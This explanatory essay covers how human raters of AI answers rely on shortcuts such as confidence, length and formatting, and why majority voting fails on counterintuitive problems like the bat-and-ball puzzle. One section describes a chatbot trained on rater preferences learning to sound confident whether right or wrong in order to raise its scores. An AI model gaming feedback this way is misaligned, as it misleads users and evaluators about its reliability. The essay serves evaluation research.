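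## Shortcuts raters use instead of checking

Checking an AI answer takes much longer than reading it. When Arena began auditing facts on its voting site in July 2026, it found about five checkable claims in the average chat answer, and nearly ten when the model could search the web. Someone comparing two answers would therefore have about 10 claims to look up, or nearly 20 with web search, and raters often take about a minute per pair. About 87% of the claims in ordinary chat were true. If errors fell at random, roughly half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

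### Answering an easier question

A rater who can't check the quality they were asked about will usually judge something easier instead, which psychologists call attribute substitution. For example, a rater asked which of two answers is more accurate can't tell from the screen, but easily notices that one sounds surer, reads more smoothly or has neater headings. The rater then answers from that impression, marking the surer-sounding answer "slightly more accurate".

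Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) retell a classic example in *Cascading Biases*. When people were asked whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter, more than 70% wrongly chose the first. Nobody can count the words in their head, so people judge by how easily examples come to mind, and it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

People often don't notice that they are answering a different question from the one they were asked, so asking how confident they are may not reveal it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the logic of arguments labelled with their source. The labels swayed people more than they swayed AI models. People were also about as confident when an argument contained a fallacy as when it didn't.

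Substituting a shortcut for checking can be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose the surer-sounding answer is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs. A rater who always picks it is right 70% of the time and needs perhaps ten seconds per pair. If proper checking takes ten minutes, the developer gets 60 quick labels in the time one careful label takes. For a rough comparison of two chatbots, that could be a good use of the rater's time.

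Raters who go by confidence all make the same mistake on the other 30% of pairs. Adding raters doesn't help, because if they all use this shortcut, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater. The shortcut is worse still if one of the chatbots tends to sound sure when it is wrong, because then the errors all favour that chatbot.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two experiments that tested whether raters take this shortcut on factual accuracy. They compared raters' judgements with careful checks of the same answers. The models had summarised news articles, written product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

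In the first experiment, one group of raters checked each of 900 texts for ten faults. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting material in the prompt) lowered it much less, so an overall preference score under-represents both.

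That could mean the raters didn't mind factual errors or didn't notice them. The second experiment suggests they mostly didn't notice them. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. A third was to use simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth was to use long words and technical terms. The models wrote 1,500 texts, some without any style instruction. A third group of raters confirmed that the texts had the intended styles, although they also found the simple texts less assertive.

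Raters then looked for faults, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out the model's refusals.

| Style instruction | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found one | Faulty answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | At least 79% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | At least 43% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | At least 91% |
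| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | At least 80% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | At least 76% |

The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. It is calculated from the other two columns, using the generous assumption that every error the raters reported was real. Assertive answers contained more errors than any other kind except simple ones, but raters reported the fewest errors in them. Complexity made little difference to the number of errors raters reported.

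Lack of time explains this better than carelessness does. In the first experiment, the researchers planted answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked them down more than 97% of the time. But raters earned 60 pence per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to check two answers for seven kinds of fault, and they were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

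The planted answers also showed that one bad impression affects other judgements. Raters said these answers contained more factual errors and contradicted themselves more often, although neither depends on which prompt the answer belongs to. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of an answer and let it influence how they judge each fault. If so, asking about accuracy separately won't necessarily help. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Having crowd raters score each quality separately brought no significant improvement.

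The second experiment has some weaknesses. Its sample works out at about 60 texts per style, so the 12.5% for cautious answers represents only a handful of faulty texts. The researchers did the checking themselves and had a result in mind. Each instruction also produced a new answer, rather than the same claims in a different tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, and errors in the assertive ones may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone.

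The experiment also used models from 2023, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, which are far behind current ones. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make raters rely more on tone or could make the problem smaller. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

### The same answer in different words

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided one of these weaknesses by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the explanation. People saw a question and a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The explanation opened with a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The rest of the explanation was long, short or missing. For one of the three models, the median length was 115 words for long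 explanations and 34 for short ones.

People believed answers more when the wording was surer, with every model and type of question. They also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation least. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people who had read long explanations rated the right one more likely to be correct 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw no explanation and 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% is too small to show that long explanations made judgement worse.

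These people mostly lacked the knowledge to check for themselves, and on the trivia questions the instructions forbade them to look anything up. Raters might do better with a search engine, which Hosking's raters had, and enough time.

Whether an answer expresses doubt may affect people's reliance on it more than whether it sounds confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Americans saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and just as often on plain statements such as "The answer is". They relied on hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

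The researchers found much the same thing in public preference data. Raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones, but they also slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. Hosking's raters likewise gave cautious answers the lowest scores and scored assertive answers only a little above normal ones. Raters may have been right to mark down some of the hedged answers in the preference data, since an answer that expresses uncertainty may also be a worse answer.

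### Do some people take more shortcuts?

A rating leaves few traces of how the rater reached it. Malaviya and colleagues studied how people write test questions, a task that leaves more traces. They asked 73 people on Mechanical Turk to read short Wikipedia passages and write hard multiple-choice questions about them, and collected 1,225 questions. Software recorded every keystroke and how long each question took.

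The team looked for signs of six shortcuts. Some writers worked quickly or typed little. Some took the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, or copied the passage's wording. Some listed the correct answer first, presumably because it was already in their mind, or repeatedly wrote the same kind of question.

To test whether these signs were related to how people think, Malaviya and colleagues gave the writers two versions of the cognitive reflection test, which consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. One version had seven mostly numerical problems, and the other used verbal problems to reduce the effect of arithmetic skill. They invited 59 writers, and 49 took part. Writers with lower scores tended to show more signs of shortcuts. The correlations were moderate, and strongest for a measure that combined several signs. General ability could explain some of this,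 because someone who finds the problems hard may also find it hard to write a good question.

Shortcuts also tended to occur together, with 14% of the writers in the top quarter on at least four of the six signs. Only about 4% would be if the signs were unrelated. Some of the signs overlap, since a person who types little will also finish sooner, but a minority of writers seem to account for much of the problem.

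Writers who used more shortcuts wrote worse questions. More of their questions were invalid, and more could be answered by matching words in the passage. Models given only part of the material, such as the question without the passage, answered them correctly more often. A model trained on questions from the third of writers who used the most shortcuts, by the combined measure, answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on as many questions from randomly chosen writers.

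Malaviya and colleagues found no sign that people took more shortcuts over the course of the task, but this is weak evidence about fatigue because each person was limited to 32 questions. It is also uncertain how far any of the results apply to rating, since copying a sentence makes for a bad question, but a rater who picks the surer-sounding answer will often be right.

### Length, formatting and tone

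LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) analysed votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and found that length predicted voters' choices more strongly than formatting did. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a voter choosing between two otherwise equal chatbots would pick an answer that is one standard deviation longer 56% of the time. For lists, the figure would be just under 51%.

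Raters don't always prefer longer answers. Hosking's raters liked longer answers until the text became repetitive. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no significant effect of length in votes on SciArena, a site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions. Answers with more citations did slightly worse there, losing 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in citations, but voters liked a wider variety of citations.

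Longer answers often contain more information, so votes alone don't show whether people like length for its own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Across the five features, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions (an average correlation of −0.12), whereas a reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36).

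So people don't simply like padding, and part of the advantage of long answers in ordinary votes probably comes from their content. But some of the rewrites were close to parody, such as one that turned a plain remark that exercise helps blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People who reject that may still favor an answer that is a third longer than it needs to be.

The measured preference for formatting was also smaller in a controlled comparison than in natural ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had two people compare formatted answers with plain prose on 30 pairs, and they preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. With so few judgements, the margin of error is about 13 points, so they may have had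 no preference. Formatting is also hard to separate from length, because answers with lists are usually longer. When LMSYS left length out of its analysis of Arena votes, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used an AI model to sort Arena answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After they adjusted for length, formatting and which chatbot wrote the answer, the effect of a very positive tone was small, with a coefficient of 0.029 compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

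### How voting sites adjust for style

These coefficients come from the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each chatbot instead of each answer and an extra term for style:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γz)))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ (gamma) is how much that difference sways voters. For length, LMSYS divides the difference by the total, (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), and then rescales it. This makes a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

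Chatbots A and B are compared many times, and the difference in length between their answers varies. If A wins more often when its answer is especially long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, not to A's score. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. With γ at 0.249, A would be expected to win only 54% of the time if the answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes the same kind of correction for an AI judge. The correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that length had influenced the AI judge more than it influenced Arena's voters.

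When LMSYS first made the adjustment, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Other sites have followed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes adjusting for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. But the right adjustment depends on the task. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that style had different effects for web search answers, so the site went back to the ordinary formula for them.

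The adjustment can't show that voters were wrong to like the style. Long answers might win on one site because they explain more, and on another because padding looks thorough. If the votes are the same, γ will be too, and on the first site the adjustment will take away credit that the chatbot deserved. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Randomly varying the length would show whether length itself wins votes, but not whether voters are right to reward it. A voter may reasonably prefer a list of instructions to a paragraph with the same content.

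A site can't tell from votes alone whether voters reward errors, so Arena tried to measure factuality separately. Software extracted more than two million claims from past answers, and AI agents searched the web to estimate how likely each was to be true. The answer with the higher average wins on factuality, and the site can combine that result with the human vote, with factuality weighted at 25% by default. Across chatbots, popularity and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. As factuality got more weight, OpenAI's models generally kept their rank or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's kept theirs or fell.

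A weak correlation between chatbots' averages doesn't prove that voters chose the false answer in any particular pair. Averaging also gives a trivial slip the same weight as a dangerous one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the measure is pedantic and that most people would prefer a helpful answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is 100% true.

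### Good cues and how training spoils them

Clear, confident and well-organised answers are often better. A person who knows a subject usually writes about it more fluently than one who doesn't, so a rater who ignored fluency would lose useful information.

*Relying on the Unreliable* shows how well a cue can work. In another part of the study, people played 50 rounds with an AI that sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. After each round, they learned whether they had been right to trust it. They made the right decision 97% of the time, on capital cities that most of them didn't know. The researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the figure for all participants would be lower, but going by tone clearly worked very well. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, people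 similarly became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Raters on most projects don't get this kind of feedback, so they can't learn when a cue stops working, and training can cause that to happen. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It is then right 87.5% of the time when it sounds confident and 25% of the time when it hedges, so a rater who prefers confident answers is using a good cue.

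The developer then trains the chatbot on those preferences. It can get a higher score by learning more facts, which is hard, or by dropping "I'm not sure", which is easy. Suppose it ends up sounding confident in 99% of its answers, right or wrong. A confident answer is now right 70% of the time, no more often than any other answer, so the cue is worthless. The chatbot's ratings go up even though it knows no more than before and the raters' habits haven't changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

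Developers also have a commercial reason to aim for what voters like. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that the site later described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It was one of the models that fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone. The drop shows that the customised version's style had helped it win votes, but not that it was less accurate than the ordinary version.

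An unreliable cue can keep harming people's decisions after it becomes reliable. In another version of the capital-cities game, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and then its expressed confidence matched its accuracy for the remaining 30. People made the right decision in only 86% of those later rounds, but they recovered to 98% when the AI had instead begun by hedging on five correct answers.

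## Problems where the obvious answer is wrong

A question can mislead raters whatever the tone or length of the answers. In a counterintuitive problem, the most appealing first answer is wrong, so most quick answers share the same mistake. Psychologists have given such problems to tens of thousands of people. Because the correct answers are known, researchers can measure how often people agree on something false, which they usually can't do with preference data.

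### The bat and the ball

Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make the original cognitive reflection test. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets (5 minutes, not 100). In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is on which day it covered half the lake (day 47, not day 24). Of 3,428 people, mostly American students, 17% solved all three and 33% solved none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute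 of Technology, 48% solved all three.

*Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) pooled results from 118 studies that used the test. The bat-and-ball problem was the hardest of the test's three questions, and 32% of 41,004 people solved it. Nearly everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. In *Slower is not always better*, 259 people answered 10 cents and 15 gave some other wrong answer.

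People who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong tend to think it is easy. Frederick asked people to guess what share of others would solve it. Those who had wrongly answered 10 cents guessed 92%, and those who had correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%. If a developer asked raters to flag difficult items for a second look, the raters who got this one wrong would be the least likely to flag it.

Frederick and Andrew Meyer returned to the problem in 2023, in 59 studies with 72,310 participants. *Now here's a tour de force for ya* (2024) quotes their conclusion that many people keep their first answer "even when directly confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicts it". *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) describes the experiments. In one control group, 13% of people solved the problem. Warning people to be careful because many get it wrong raised this to 23%. In other experiments,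 telling people that 10 cents was not the answer added 16 to 23 percentage points, but many still failed. When people were asked to consider whether the answer might be 5 cents, 31% got it right, and when they were told to enter 5 cents, 77% did.

Some of the remaining 23% presumably weren't reading the instructions, so inattention probably explains part of the failure in the other experiments too. But Meyer and Frederick also found evidence that people check their answer and accept it because it is nearly right. A ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1.00 differ by 90 cents, which is close to the dollar the problem asks for. If the bat costs only 60 cents more, the same subtraction gives a ball at 50 cents and a bat at 60, which is obviously wrong because they differ by only 10 cents. As Meyer and Frederick made the price difference smaller, people slowed down and the share who solved the problem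 rose from 14% to 57%.

The problem is now so well known that some people remember the answer. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found signs that growing familiarity with the test had affected scores, but these signs came only from the online studies. Many raters also work online, so they may be more familiar with such puzzles than the public is. Researchers often change the story and the numbers to get round this. *Adieu Bias*, a training study with French speakers, describes a park with 140 adults and children, where adults outnumber children by 100. The tempting answer is 40 children and the correct one is 20, so remembering "5 cents" doesn't help.

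### The Monty Hall problem

A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a door the contestant didn't choose to reveal a goat, and then offers to let the contestant switch. Most people see two closed doors, assume that each has a 50% chance of hiding the car, and stay.

Switching wins two times in three. The contestant's first choice is right a third of the time, and then switching loses. The other two-thirds of the time, the car is behind one of the other two doors. The host can't open that door, so switching to the remaining closed door wins.

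In the Monty Hall problem, almost everyone stays with their first door and puts the chance of winning at 50%, according to a 1995 study by Donald Granberg and Thad Brown, cited in *Equiprobability principle or “no change” principle?* (Burns, 2017). In a later experiment by Granberg with four doors, only 11% of people switched the first time they played. In another study with 100 doors, of which the host opened 98, people still tended to say that the last two were equally likely. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer, 92% of the letters from the public disagreed with her, as did 65% of those from university addresses. The letters are weak evidence of what readers in general believed, because people who agree with a column have less reason to write in.

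Practice only partly corrects this mistake. Granberg and Brown had people play 50 rounds of the Monty Hall game, and they came to switch about two-thirds of the time. Someone who does that wins about 56% of rounds, compared with 67% for someone who always switches.

Burns ran his own version with 373 students in Sydney and excluded the 105 who said they had seen a similar question. He told the rest that the car was behind door A 30% of the time, door B 60% and door C 10%, and that they had chosen A. In some students' version, the host then opened C. The host would do this half the time if the car were behind A (15% of all games) and every time if it were behind B (60%), so switching to B wins 60 out of every 75 games in which the host opens C, or 80%.

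In this group, 86% correctly switched. But of the 99 people who did, only one gave the correct chance of winning, 80%. About half gave two-thirds, the answer they would get by comparing B's original 60% with A's 30% and ignoring how the host chose a door. The easier version of the problem let people make the right choice through wrong reasoning. For others, the host opened B, and a third of them switched to C even though switching would win only 40% of the time.

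If the host in the Monty Hall problem doesn't know where the car is and reveals a goat by luck, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car, so the tempting answer to the original problem becomes correct. *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (Mueser and Granberg, 1999) examines how people's decisions interact with the way the problem is defined. Previous exposure to the problem can therefore make a rater less accurate, because someone who remembers only that the answer is "switch" may mark down an AI that noticed the changed rule and answered correctly.

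### Four firemen and 996 businessmen

The third problem is about base rates, meaning how common something is before we learn anything about the particular case. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) gives this example. A group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. Person K, drawn at random, is brave. Is K more likely to be a businessman or a fireman? The tempting answer is a fireman.

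Suppose firemen are ten times as likely as businessmen to be described as brave. The odds are then 4 × 10 to 996, so the chance that K is a fireman is about 4%. Firemen would have to be 249 times as likely to fit the description for the chances to be even. Some descriptions are that informative, such as "pregnant" in a group of 996 men and 4 women. The researchers chose mild words such as "brave" and "kind" so that the group sizes would determine the answer.

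Boissin and colleagues had 101 people answer each problem twice. People had to give the first answer within three seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little capacity for reasoning. The second answer had no time limit. Before any training, the first answers were right 27% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, and the final answers were right 54% and 60% of the time. Both rates for first answers were below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. When the description and the numbers pointed to the same answer, people were right 96% of the time even on the first answer, so they weren't clicking at random.

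### Why voting makes these errors worse

Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote. If each of five raters independently has a probability p of being right, at least three are right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right. If p is 60%, they add up to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. If p is 35%, they add up to 0.181 + 0.049 + 0.005, or about 24%. Adding raters raises the first total and lowers the second.

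| Raters | Majority is right if each has a 60% chance | Majority is right if each has a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 24% |
| 25 | 85% | 6% |
| 101 | 98% | About 0.1% |

If 32% of people solve the bat-and-ball problem, as in the pooled studies, a majority of five people gets it right 19% of the time. If only 13% solve it, as in Meyer and Frederick's control group, a majority gets it right 2% of the time.

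The developer couldn't detect the problem by measuring agreement between raters either. Suppose 13% of raters give the correct answer, 5 cents, and everyone else says 10 cents. Two raters will then agree 77% of the time, about as often as the most consistent group in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. When they agree, they are both wrong 98% of the time.

Average accuracy can also mislead a developer about whether voting will help. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the items and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority of five is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, for an average of 58%. Voting has made the labels slightly less accurate, although the table shows 60% accuracy rising to 68%. To predict the effect of voting, a developer needs to know how accuracy varies between items.

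Giving more weight to confident raters might help, but the evidence is mixed. Boissin and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers. Before any training, one group was about 21 percentage points less confident in its wrong final answers than in its correct answers to the easy problems. In the other group the difference was only 7 points, and for first answers it was about zero. Some people who answer wrongly seem to sense a problem, but many don't.

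### Slowing down, paying for accuracy and knowing the rule

If quick thinking causes these mistakes, telling people to think slowly should prevent them. Many experiments have compared people who hurry with people who take their time, but a difference between the two groups could mean that hurrying does harm, that slowing down helps, or both. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) added a control group that worked at its own pace.

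The study had 1,706 participants and 23,292 answers. Each participant answered 12 problems of six types, including base-rate problems. One group was told to give the first answer that came to mind, and another to reflect deeply on each problem. People in a third group could win a 50-cent bonus if they answered one randomly chosen question correctly. The remaining 235 people gave a fast answer and then a slow one to every problem.

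| Group | People | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer fast | 240 | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Control | 746 | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Bonus for accuracy | 248 | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Told to think slowly | 237 | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

Hurrying lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, and this result held in every analysis. Slowing down raised accuracy by only 2.7 points and took about a quarter more time. That gain was statistically significant in only one of the main analyses, and it disappeared when Lawson and colleagues adjusted for how many of the relevant rules people knew. A developer who sets tight time limits could therefore expect to gain more by relaxing them than by telling unhurried raters to think harder. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* reports the same pattern in Meyer's bat-and-ball research, where time pressure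 greatly reduced the share of correct answers but encouraging people to take longer had little effect.

People offered the bonus scored about two points higher than the control group, again with uncertain significance. The bonus was small, and people had only one chance to win it. But Lawson and colleagues describe an experiment in Nairobi that offered a month's salary for correct answers. People took much longer, yet did hardly any better on five of the six tasks. The exception was Frederick's test, where the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people can do the arithmetic for at least one of its questions, so extra effort can help, though it helps less when someone doesn't know how to solve the problem. Brañas-Garza and colleagues, with many more people but ordinary payments, found that incentives made no difference to scores on Frederick's test.

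Differences between people were much larger than the effects of the instructions. People who had solved none of Frederick's three problems got 42.0% of the 12 problems right, and those who had solved all three got 70.4%. Each additional Frederick problem solved was associated with an increase in accuracy about as large as the difference between the fast and slow groups.

Knowing the right rule mattered even more. One of the problems describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. People tend to rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Lawson and colleagues had tested who knew the rule at least a day earlier, using a question that involved no stereotype. They asked whether Sally's car is more likely to be green, to have Bluetooth speakers,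 or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers.

In the control group, people who had missed both plain questions about a rule got 26.5% of the matching harder problems right, while those who had answered both correctly got 68.5%. If those rates applied to every item, a majority of five raters who didn't know the rule would be right 12% of the time, and a majority of five who did would be right 82% of the time.

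Part of the difference reflects general ability, because people who knew one rule tended to know the others. Knowing an unrelated rule was associated with a rise in success from 35.6% to 66.3%. After the researchers adjusted for this and for test scores, knowing the matching rule still predicted success much better than knowing a randomly chosen one. But they measured what people already knew and didn't randomly assign who learned the rule, so the study can't show how much learning it would help someone.

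### One short explanation

Boissin and colleagues did teach the rule. Between two sets of base-rate problems, everyone tried three practice problems. After each one, the training group read a short explanation that gave the correct answer and the usual wrong one, while the control group read no explanation. One explanation was about K, a brave person from a group with many more businessmen than firemen. It pointed out that some businessmen are brave too, so K is more likely to be a brave businessman than a brave fireman.

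| | First answers, before | First answers, after | Final answers, before | Final answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 27% | 75% | 54% | 86% |
| No explanation | 40% | 46% | 60% | 70% |

The final answers improved by 33 percentage points with the explanation and 11 without it. Lawson's participants improved by less than three points when they thought slowly. The comparison is rough because the problems differed, but the explanation gave people the rule they were missing, whereas an instruction to reflect leaves them to find it themselves.

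The trained group might have learned only to choose the larger group every time, which would fail on the example of the pregnant person. Boissin and colleagues asked people to justify their answer to the last problem. In the training group, 35 of the 40 people who got it right gave a correct reason, so most of them evidently understood the point. In the control group, 23 of the 32 who got it right gave a correct reason.

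The team found a similar improvement with problems like Linda's, and the benefits lasted at least two months. In an earlier study, the same researchers explained the bat-and-ball problem to people. Most people solved new versions afterwards, and most of those who had previously fallen for the tempting answer got the problem right on their first, hurried attempt. By contrast, many people stayed stuck when Meyer and Frederick told them that 10 cents was wrong without explaining the mistake.

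The explanation didn't work for everybody in the base-rate study, where 12% of the trained group gave the stereotyped answer throughout. People who had learned about base rates also did no better than the control group on Linda-type problems, or on a question about what place you are in after overtaking the car in fifth (the answer is fifth, not fourth). To use this method, a developer has to know in advance what kind of mistake raters will make. That seems feasible for a common error in reading medical statistics, but not for an open-ended stream of prompts where nobody has yet identified the likely mistakes.

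### Do correct answers start as intuitions?

After the training, people mostly got the base-rate problems right on their first answer. The share of problems on which both the first and final answers were right rose by 48 percentage points, while the share on which people began wrong and ended right fell by 16.

It is less clear how untrained people arrive at correct answers. On the base-rate problems, the control group got 40% right at first and 60% at the end, so up to two-thirds of the correct final answers could have been correct from the start. But in a pilot of the bat-and-ball problem by Lawson and colleagues, 8 of 88 people were right on their fast answer and 28 were right after reflecting. At most 8 of those 28 started with the correct answer.

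*The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a blog post by a researcher who studies such tests, describes a continuing dispute about how many people solve these problems without reflection. Both sides accept that some do. When the researcher and colleagues had people think aloud, about 20% to 80% of correct answers came without signs of reflection, depending on the problem, with the bat and ball at the high end. That is hard to reconcile with Lawson's 9%, but the two methods measure different things. A person thinking aloud without a time limit may set up the right equation immediately and never voice a wrong answer. That would count as unreflective, although the same person might fail if they had to answer at once.

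Meyer doubts that most correct answers are intuitive. CUHK Business School reports his objection that earlier studies gave people many variants of the bat-and-ball problem, so their later "intuitions" may have been quick applications of a solution they had just learned. In *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 100 variants. Among those who learned to avoid the mistake, sudden insight was as common as careful deliberation.

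For labelling, whether speed can identify wrong answers matters more than whether a correct answer counts as an intuition. In *Slower is not always better*, correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem did take longer. But a rater who knows the type of problem may answer quickly and correctly, while another may think for several minutes and still be wrong. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* observes that psychologists have mainly identified intuitive thinking by its speed and lack of conscious control, rather than by how its errors are distributed. The distribution of errors matters more to a developer than how carefully people thought.

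### Estimates and political claims

Most hard questions don't have an appealing wrong answer. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues studied two tasks of this more ordinary kind. They hoped to train models that could predict people's considered judgements mainly from quick ones, which cost much less to collect.

In the first task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up. For example, they judged whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45 is less than 15 million. The calculation looks hard, but the angle is well over 100 degrees and Moscow has more than ten million people, so the product is over a billion. People had 15 seconds to give a probability, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. In the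 second task, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. They could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Professional fact-checkers provided the correct answers.

The team collected 18,577 judgements on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political statements. They scored each judgement by its squared error, so lower is better. If someone gives a true statement a probability of 80%, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

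Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. Many fast answers were close to 50%, and people became surer with time, though they often remained far from certain of the truth. When the researchers predicted that everyone's slow answer would be correct and completely confident, the squared error was 0.242 for political statements and 0.216 for estimates. Predicting that everyone would say 50% gave lower errors of 0.137 and 0.138.

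People rarely leaned towards the wrong answer. Their slow judgements of true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. The researchers called some questions counterintuitive because the average error on them was above 0.25. This label may overstate how many questions fooled most people. If half of the people give the right answer a probability of 90% and half give it 10%, the average error is 0.41, although the group as a whole doesn't lean either way.

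The result is encouraging for one-shot labels. On questions like these, a hurried person mostly doesn't know the answer and says so, or guesses slightly better than chance. Such errors are closer to random, so collecting more labels can reduce them. But on the bat-and-ball problem, a hurried person is confidently wrong, and nearly everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer.

But the study may understate what slow thinking can do. People could stop early, so some "slow" answers took 30 seconds or less, and everyone was revising an answer they had already given. Evans and colleagues suggest that tasks needing more thought and research would produce bigger differences. The participants were also volunteers who wanted to improve their judgement. In a pilot with paid Mechanical Turk workers, the team struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without encouraging workers to look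 up the estimates.

### From puzzles to ordinary labels

Psychologists choose these puzzles because people get them wrong. Frederick picked the other two questions in his test because they produced the same kind of impulsive mistake as the bat-and-ball problem. Lawson and colleagues warn that their problems don't represent many real situations, and that the results may not apply to non-statistical problems or to choices that depend on taste. So a solution rate of 32% is very weak evidence of how often raters misjudge an average chatbot answer.

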